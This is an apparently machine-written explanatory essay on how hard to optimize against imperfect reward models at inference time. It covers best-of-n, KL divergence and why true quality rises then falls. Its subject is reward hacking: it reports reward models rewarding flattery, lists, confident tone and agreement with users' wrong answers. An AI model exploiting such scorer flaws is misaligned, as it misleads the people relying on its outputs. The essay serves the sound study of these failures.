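# Choosing how hard to optimize against an imperfect reward at inference time

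## Optimization pressure and imperfect rewards

Inference-time optimization is a family of methods for improving the output of a generative model without retraining it. While the model is answering, a program draws several candidates and keeps one, steers the generation as it runs, or searches through partial answers. Each method needs a computable score for any candidate, usually from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict how good an output is. Reward models make mistakes. Optimizing harder for a higher score improves the outputs up to a point, but in many of the cases researchers have measured, the outputs then get worse while their scores keep rising, so someone has to decide how hard to optimize.

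In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, write multiple solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. A reward model scored each solution, and the procedure returned the one with the top score. With a perfect scorer, more solutions could only help, since one correct solution is enough. With the actual reward model, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell, reaching 71.5% at 512 solutions per problem, even though the language model stayed the same. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to odd solutions unlike anything the reward model trained on. Larger sets contain more of these, and some score well for reasons unrelated to correct reasoning.

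The reference policy is the language model that writes the candidates, before any selection or steering. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is what we actually want, which in this experiment is a correct final answer. Best-of-n means drawing n candidates and returning the one with the highest proxy reward. In maths, a program can determine the true reward by checking the answer against an answer key. For a summary or a piece of advice, the true reward is a person's considered preference, and collecting enough of those to draw a curve is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one large reward model in place of human judges. A reward model used this way is called a gold reward model.

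Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure pushes outputs towards a high proxy reward. The peak is the amount of pressure at which expected true reward is highest. Beyond the peak is the range called overoptimization, or reward hacking, where more pressure raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the peak the hacking threshold and define it as the largest value of a method's setting beyond which true reward drops even though proxy reward and distance from the reference policy both keep growing.

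The setting that controls optimization pressure depends on the method. In best-of-n it is n, the number of candidates, since the best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. A sampler with an acceptance threshold draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first whose proxy reward reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold means more pressure. Soft best-of-n picks among n candidates at random, with odds that grow with proxy reward, and a lower selection temperature brings it closer to always taking the top one. In diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, the guidance scale sets how strongly each step pushes towards the prompt or the reward. A search through step-by-step solutions has two settings, its width, which is the number of partial solutions it tries or keeps at each stage, and its depth, which is the number of steps it goes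 down.

### Why reward models err

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training fits scores to these choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the statistical difficulties with this approach: the labels are noisy and subjective, annotators differ in expertise and values, and the data determine only differences between scores. Khalaf and colleagues raise another problem, which is that aims such as safety or helpfulness are hard to express as a single number.

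A comparison dataset covers a small part of what a language model can write, and selecting for high reward moves outputs away from that part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy on the kind of answers it trained on and its accuracy on the answers that optimization produces. Harder optimization may make those answers less like the labelled ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reports that many reward models for reasoning tasks lose accuracy when the problems come from a different domain or level of difficulty, or when the solutions come in a different format.

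High accuracy on held-out comparisons is only weak reassurance about a reward model, because it is an average over ordinary pairs of answers. Best-of-n acts on the score of the single top-scoring answer, and Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about that answer.

Some reward model errors are well documented because they involve surface features that experimenters can add or remove. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to strengthen one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest roughly the same, then compared the models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This was partly due to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers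 used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The answers with lists may often have been better, but a reward model can still learn to treat a list as a sign of quality and favor it in cases where it isn't one.

Reward models can also be biased on maths problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, on questions with known answers, including GSM8K. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured the response that agreed with the user on between 24% and 63% of the questions that each had ranked correctly without the suggestion.

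The results for length were less consistent. Long answers are overrepresented among the winners in preference datasets, a pattern that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces through several earlier studies, and an old reward model in Fein and colleagues' test did favour long solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, erred the other way, sometimes ranking a short wrong solution above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that reward models rely on several correlated features at once, so a fix aimed at length can shift the optimization pressure to another feature, most likely flattery or a confident tone. It seems safest to assume that any reward model in use has errors of this kind, including some that nobody has looked for.

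### Measuring pressure with KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far selection has moved a model's outputs. If p(y) is the probability that the reference policy produces output y, and q(y) is the probability that the whole procedure, including selection, returns it, then the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it grows as the procedure concentrates on outputs that the reference policy seldom produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

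For best-of-n there is a well-known formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by proxy reward and giving each a percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its percentile has density 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the selected output's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over selected outputs, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

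This KL divergence does not depend on the reward model's quality. It measures how far the outputs move, but not in which direction. Best-of-16 moves them 1.84 nats whether the scores are excellent or worthless.

For some years papers treated the formula as exact, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) briefly recounts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

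| n | Formula (nats) | True KL, two equally likely outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact: no two outputs share a score, and the scores of the reference policy's outputs follow a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. A language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many possible answers, so it cannot meet the second condition exactly. In practice, the size of the error depends on how likely the same output is to appear twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and n at 100, that is a negligible 0.02 nats. Worked maths solutions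 rarely repeat word for word, so the formula should be close for them. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, the formula is already a loose upper bound at n of about 20.

The error matters little to someone who chooses n directly from a best-of-n curve. It matters more to someone who applies a fixed budget in nats to every prompt, because the same n may correspond to five nats on one prompt and less than one on another.

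### Why KL cannot compare one method with another

KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within a single method, and Gao and colleagues found smooth, predictable curves when they plotted reward against it. It is a poor measure for comparing methods. They found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the proxy reward, used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to degrade them. They attribute this to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, so its KL grows roughly as log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

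Two made-up cases show the problem with using KL divergence to measure optimization. Suppose a reference policy begins half its solutions with "First" and half with "Let's", and the choice doesn't affect what follows. A procedure that always produces "First" has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference policy, more than best-of-4, but changes neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. Now suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that wrongly raises the reward model's score. A procedure that makes such answers fifty times as common, or one in twenty, and leaves everything else in proportion has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats, less than a quarter of that for best-of-4. Gao and colleagues make the general points that changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL, and that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

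They suggest the proxy reward itself as another measure of optimization pressure, because every method raises it. On that scale, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike, though not the same. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak. No known unit of pressure allows a safe limit for one method to carry over to another. A limit of three nats found for best-of-n is little help in choosing a guidance scale or a search width, so the peak has to be found in each method's own setting.

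### Stopping for cost and stopping for quality

There are two reasons not to raise n further. The first is the computation required. Best-of-n generates and scores n full outputs to return one, and the gains shrink as n grows even when the reward model is perfect. Beirami and colleagues show that, under the reward used for selection, the selected output beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% at n = 16 and 97% at n = 32, so doubling the computation raises it by only three percentage points. By this criterion, the best n depends on the price of computation and the value of a slightly better answer, and it rises as computation gets cheaper.

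The other reason to limit optimization, and the more important one here, is that the outputs get worse. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) mentions both diminishing returns and outright loss of performance as weaknesses of best-of-n. The two can look similar on a graph for a while, since a curve flattens before it turns down, but they need different remedies. Faster hardware or a more efficient sampler helps with the computing expense but doesn't fix a reward model that scores wrong answers above right ones. Methods can even rank differently depending on whether the limit is on computation or KL divergence. In Beirami and colleagues' analysis, an acceptance threshold raises reward more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n raises it more for a given KL divergence.

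In the GSM8K experiment, 512 solutions were too many to choose from, even with unlimited computation. Someone who had already generated all 512 would have done better, on average, to discard most of them at random and take the top-scoring solution from the few that remained.

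## Why true quality rises and then falls

In the simplest account of an imperfect reward model, its score equals the true reward plus random noise. If the noise is ordinary, more candidates still give better outputs on average. The top scorer among many candidates is likely to owe more of its score to luck than the top scorer among a few, but this only makes the selected output worse than its score suggests. For quality to fall, a higher score has to go with lower quality somewhere near the top of the ranking.

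### Noise causes disappointment, not a fall

Suppose the proxy reward is X + Z, where X is the true reward, Z is the noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected true reward of a candidate with proxy reward s:

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula adds the average true reward to a fixed share of the amount by which a candidate's score exceeds the average score. That share is the fraction of score variance that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise vary equally, the share is one half, so a candidate that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward only 2 points above average.

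If quality and noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best of 10 candidates has an average proxy reward of about 2.2 and an average true reward of about 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. Both the true reward and its shortfall from the proxy reward roughly double. Khalaf and colleagues compare the shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. More noise reduces the share of the proxy reward that comes from true quality, but never makes it negative. Even with a very noisy score of this kind, the true reward therefore keeps rising with n, though slowly.

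The curves Gao and colleagues measured did fall, so they concluded that the noise must have been of a different kind or that something else was going on. They mainly suspect the problem described earlier, that strong selection finds answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n never gets worse as n grows if the noise is independent of quality and has a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upwards). Normal noise meets this condition, and so does Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. For any noise that doesn't meet it, they show that there is some true reward with just two possible values for which a higher score sometimes means lower expected quality.

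### Only the top of the ranking matters

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it helps to work with percentiles again. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of candidates whose proxy reward is at percentile u. The selected output's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the derivation of the KL formula, so the expected true reward is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, this average depends on an ever smaller part of Q. With 64 candidates, 47% of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of the ranking. Gui and colleagues also derive the effect of drawing one more candidate:

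V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra candidate makes a difference only if it beats the best one so far. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the best so far lies below percentile u and the new one lies above it, and dQ(u) is the change in average quality at that percentile. V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, because otherwise nothing in the integral is negative. The factor is largest at u = n/(n+1), so whether a hundredth candidate helps depends mostly on how quality changes around the 99th percentile.

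In one of their experiments, best-of-n accuracy fell when the highest-scored answers were less accurate than average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems, and the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored them. When the reward model received both the problem and the answer, the highest-scored 1% of answers were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than average, and best-of-n accuracy did not clearly fall. When it received only the answer, the highest-scored 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average, and best-of-n accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. The missing problem text may not be the whole cause, since the chat format also changed, and hiding the problem while keeping the format produced no clear fall.

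### Heavy-tailed errors

Q can fall when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

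Kwa and colleagues study a sampler that accepts only outputs scoring at least t. They prove that if the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the reference policy's average as t grows. This happens because high scores at extreme thresholds come from huge errors and give almost no information about quality. The condition on the error is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. They also prove that if the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs grows without limit as t grows.

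Gui and colleagues work out the corresponding limits for best-of-n when the true reward is bounded:

| Independent error | Expected true reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best possible value |
| Laplace | Levels off between the average and the best |
| Student's t, Pareto or log-normal | Returns to the average |

Whether a very high score still indicates a good output depends on how much rarer slightly larger errors are. For standard normal noise, an error of 6 is about 245 times less likely than an error of 5, so a high score strongly favours better outputs, which need less error to reach it. For Laplace noise with a scale of 1, each extra unit of error is about 2.7 times less likely, however large the error already is. For a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 6 is about half as likely as an error of 5, and an error of 51 is almost as likely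 as one of 50. When errors are that large, a very high score barely favours good outputs over mediocre ones.

Heavy-tailed errors can make true quality rise and then fall, but the fall may come late. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found clear falls for Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the tail is still technically heavy but looks close to normal, quality was still rising at 512 candidates. Independent errors of this kind only bring quality back to the average in the limit, so they can't explain why best-of-n would end up worse than picking at random.

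Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor safeguard. Suppose that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and that a procedure raises the frequency of such answers to one in a thousand without otherwise changing the relative probabilities of answers. The average proxy reward rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats and the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. A small KL divergence does keep the gain in proxy reward small if the reward is light-tailed.

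Kwa and colleagues found evidence against heavy-tailed errors in real reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores. Producing the best string they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This evidence is limited because they tested only two reward models, measured scores rather than errors, and could search only a tiny part of the space of possible strings. Still, it makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the falls in true quality that researchers see in practice.

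### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality should not fall, yet Gao and colleagues measured a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality. They also mention that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

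This kind of dependence can do damage even when the reward model is unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. For outputs with quality between −1 and 1, the score has normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. For all other outputs, the score is exact. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But if a sampler accepts only outputs that score above a threshold, their average quality falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.31 at a threshold of 3.5. Excellent outputs are rare, and at high thresholds, mediocre outputs with large positive errors greatly outnumber them.

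At still higher thresholds, average quality in this example slowly rises again. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues report, because almost every accepted output eventually comes from the noisy range, and within that range, outputs with quality near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Their broader point still holds, since with independent error of this kind the limit would have been infinite.

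Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal errors whose spread depends on true quality. Higher true quality shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards, but a larger spread matters more at the extremes, so nearly all candidates with extreme scores come from the quality level with the largest spread. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than picking at random once n is large enough.

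In simulations of this kind, the true reward had a mean of 0 and a minimum of about −1.73. In the worst case, the expected true reward fell by 1.94 from its peak, to below the average of a random pick. In one setting where best-of-n failed, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

For problems with checkable answers, this dependence on quality is simple because an answer is either correct or incorrect. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between correct and incorrect answers. If a fraction p of the reference policy's answers are correct, then n candidates contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect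 one.

At small n, the contest depends on typical scores. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, it depends on which group's top score grows faster, which is a matter of the upper tails. Combining the two gives four typical curves:

| Effect of a second candidate | Group that wins at very large n | Typical accuracy curve |
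|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Correct | Rises throughout |
| Accuracy rises | Incorrect | Rises, then falls |
| Accuracy falls | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Accuracy falls | Incorrect | Falls throughout |

Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. If μc > μw and σw > σc, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, so with enough candidates the highest-scoring one will probably be incorrect.

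Yano and colleagues estimate when this happens by using μ + σ√(2 log n) as an approximation to the highest of n normal scores. Setting the two groups' highest scores equal gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Take means of 1.5 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and a model that is right half the time. Accuracy is the probability that the top-scoring candidate is correct. Numerical integration gives:

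| Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

Accuracy peaks at 10 or 11 candidates, falls back to about one half at 1,000, and would approach zero with unlimited candidates.

The function Q, the chance that a candidate is correct given its score, rises up to the 92nd percentile, where it reaches 79%, and then starts to fall. It drops below one half only in about the top one in 2,000 candidates. Accuracy starts to decline long before selection reaches that region, because an extra candidate lowers accuracy as soon as the winners it adds are correct less often than the winners they replace.

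In this example n* = exp(4.5), or about 90, which is far beyond the peak. Stopping there would give an accuracy of 0.69, while stopping at about an eighth as many candidates would give 0.76. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale "rather than the exact optimizer", although they report that it agreed well with the best n in their own simulations. They base an early-stopping rule on the same formula.

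The formula also gives a poor estimate of the crossover. The two groups' top scores are equal when both lie 3 standard deviations above their means, since 1.5 + 3 = 1.5 × 3. The approximation √(2 log n) reaches 3 at n = 90, but it overstates the typical best of n normal scores. The typical best score in each group reaches 3 standard deviations above the mean only with about 500 answers per group, or 1,000 in total. This fits the table, where correct and incorrect answers are about equally likely to win at 1,000.

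### How often real scores meet the condition

To test whether real reward models fit this picture, Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked ones to score a public dataset with 10,000 answers per problem. They report score statistics for three pairings of a maths dataset with a language model, which gives 18 combinations of pairing and reward model. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger score variance in 16. At the level of individual problems, both conditions held in 71% of cases.

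That doesn't mean accuracy falls on 71% of problems at any n that someone would actually use. For four of the reward models, accuracy averaged over all problems was still rising between 4,096 and 8,192 candidates. One reason is that the crossover can be at an enormous n when the rewards for correct and incorrect answers have similar spreads. For answers from Pythia-12B, an older open model, to problems from the MATH dataset, one reward model's scores had a variance of 11 for incorrect answers and 9.6 for correct ones, with means 3.27 apart. Putting these pooled figures into the formula gives an n* of around 10⁴⁸. This number is imprecise because the variances are rounded, but it is far more candidates than anyone will ever draw.

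Another reason is that variance counts very low scores as well as very high ones. A group of incorrect answers can have a large spread because some score very badly, which doesn't make any of them more likely to be selected. Many of the score distributions in the data have longer tails on the low side, and the normal distribution is often a poor fit. For one reward model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on 23% of the sets of incorrect answers, compared with 43% for a version that allows skew. The condition on means and variances is a reason to check for a fall, but the upper tail is better evidence.

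Gui and colleagues examined the highest-scoring answers directly and found few problems. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering maths, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and code, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of them, peaking at 2 candidates and dropping 6 percentage points by 32. In three others, selection reduced accuracy from the second candidate onwards.

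These results are compatible with the 71% figure. A fall that starts at several hundred candidates wouldn't appear in pools of 32, and a condition on behavior at unlimited n doesn't determine whether 32 is too many.

### How many times the curve can turn

All the curves in Yano and colleagues' table have at most one turning point, but the table is based only on how a curve starts and where it ends, so it does not settle whether a curve can turn more than once in between. If there is at most one turn, someone who sees accuracy peak and begin to fall can safely stop looking for a better n. Otherwise, accuracy may rise above that peak at a larger n.

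Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward and a class of methods that includes best-of-n, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as optimization increases or has exactly one turning point. HedgeTune, their method for finding the peak from trusted scores, relies on this theorem.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the average true reward at proxy percentile u is

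Q(u) = u − 1.8u² + 0.95u³

This is bounded, and it is never negative between 0 and 1. Averaging it over the percentiles that best-of-n selects gives

V(n) = n/(n+1) − 1.8n/(n+2) + 0.95n/(n+3)

| Candidates | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1375 |
| 2 | 0.1467 |
| 4 | 0.1429 |
| 9 | 0.1398 |
| 20 | 0.1421 |
| 100 | 0.1477 |
| No limit | 0.1500 |

The expected true reward rises until n = 2, falls until n = 9, and then keeps rising. Any n of 65 or more gives a higher expected true reward than n = 2. The differences are small, but multiplying the true reward by a constant can make them arbitrarily large. Khalaf and colleagues also classify curves by whether Q slopes up or down at its two ends. Here it slopes up at both, so they would classify this case as monotonic improvement.

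The proof has a gap where it uses a known theorem about averaging a function under a family of distributions like those of best-of-n. Under this theorem, if a function stays the same for every n and changes sign once, its average changes sign at most once as n varies. The proof applies this to the slope of V at n, which is the average of Q(u) × (1/n + log u) over the selected outputs. For any given n, this product is negative at low percentiles and positive at high ones, so it changes sign once. But the theorem doesn't apply, because the product contains 1/n and so isn't the same function for every n.

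Gui and colleagues prove a version that works. Their formula for the gain from one more candidate averages the changes in Q. Those changes don't depend on n, so the theorem about sign changes applies, and V therefore can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises throughout, so does V, and if Q has a single peak, V has at most one. In the counterexample, Q has two turning points, a high point near the 41st percentile and a low point near the 85th, and V also has two.

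Suppose Q has a single peak, rising up to percentile u* and falling after it. The gain from one more candidate is a benefit from the part below u* minus a harm from the part above it. Dividing both by u*ⁿ doesn't change which is larger. The weights in both then contain (u/u*)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows if u is below u* and grows if u is above it. The scaled benefit therefore shrinks while the scaled harm grows, so once the harm is at least as large as the benefit, it stays that way for every larger n. Someone who knows that Q has a single peak can therefore stop when one more candidate wouldn't raise the expected true reward. If selection never helps, that happens at n = 1.

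If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed, Q has at most one turning point, so the four curves in Yano and colleagues' table are the only ones possible, apart from a flat line when the two distributions are identical. With a real reward model, Q may have more turning points. For example, the model might give moderately high scores to a common type of wrong answer and still score the best answers highest.

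Averaging over different prompts can also create extra turning points. Suppose the true reward at percentile u is 2u − 3.6u² for half of the prompts and 1.9u³ for the other half. Each extra candidate then makes the result worse on the first half and better on the second. The average of the two is the counterexample above, which rises, falls and rises again. Someone who could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would use one candidate for the first kind and as many as their compute allows for the second. Gui and colleagues recommend looking at prompts individually or in groups when the average Q has more than one peak.

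A curve that has risen steadily so far can still fall at larger n. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their expected true rewards at n differ by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. If the only bad region is the top 1 in 10,000 candidates, its effect on best-of-100 is at most 1% of that range, which few experiments could detect. At n = 100,000, nearly every selected output would come from that region.

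## Best-of-n: what the measured curves show

Finding out how far a best-of-n curve keeps rising requires measuring it with many more candidates than anyone would normally draw. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured it with up to 60,000 candidates per prompt. Later work still builds on the formula they found.

### The formula and its peak

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The reference policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on human-written answers. They scored pairs of the policy's answers with the gold model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They then trained proxy reward models of many sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Since the labels always matched the gold scores, disagreement among annotators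 can't explain the proxies' errors.

They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the policy's answers had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under best-of-n, the expected gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The constant α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

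Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to the original data, since they had tried several formulas and could have picked one that fitted by luck.

The curve's slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β). The peak is therefore at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), and its height is α²/(4β). (One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The reward returns to the reference policy's average at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

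With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates:

| Candidates | KL (nats) | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

This peak is very broad, with any n between about 30 and 1,000 giving at least 95% of the maximum, so finding the exact best n would gain little. An experiment that stopped at 32 candidates would show only rising reward. Past the peak, the reward falls slowly because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. It would return to the reference policy's average only at about 24 million candidates.

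The formula can't hold for every n. It predicts that the reward eventually falls without limit, but a policy with finitely many possible answers has a worst one, and best-of-n can't do worse than that. The formula is best treated as a description of the range that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects errors on answers unlike the training data, so they interpret the smaller β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust.

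Halving β while α stays the same doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. In the example above, the peak would move from 4 nats to 16, or from about 147 candidates to about 24 million. With a somewhat better reward model, experimenters may therefore see no fall at any n they can practically test.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely helped, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped much more. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention other internal results that contradict this. They found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of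 data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address this gap with their own scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, even if they differ in size and training data. If this is right, held-out loss would be a way to compare reward models of the same family that takes little compute and can be used before running best-of-n.

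Gao and colleagues compared reference policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This suggests that the KL divergence at which one policy peaks may still be a useful guide after an upgrade to a larger policy, though the evidence covers only two sizes.

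For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was R = d(α − β log d). A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

All these curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected from 10 candidates was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

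The gold reward model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, a ranking few people would agree with. The experiment measures the damage from optimizing a proxy for the gold reward model, but not the damage from any difference between the gold reward model and what people want. In an online summary of the paper, Leo Gao writes that this difference may account for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

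### Verifiers for maths problems

Problems with checkable answers need no gold reward model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K dataset and found that best-of-n accuracy on it can fall as n grows, a year before Gao and colleagues' paper. They trained a GPT-3 model to solve the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each new problem, they returned the solution with the highest verifier score.

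With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions sampled per problem increased to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger samples eventually contain too many wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 solutions in most of their experiments, which gave most of the benefit with a quarter of the compute.

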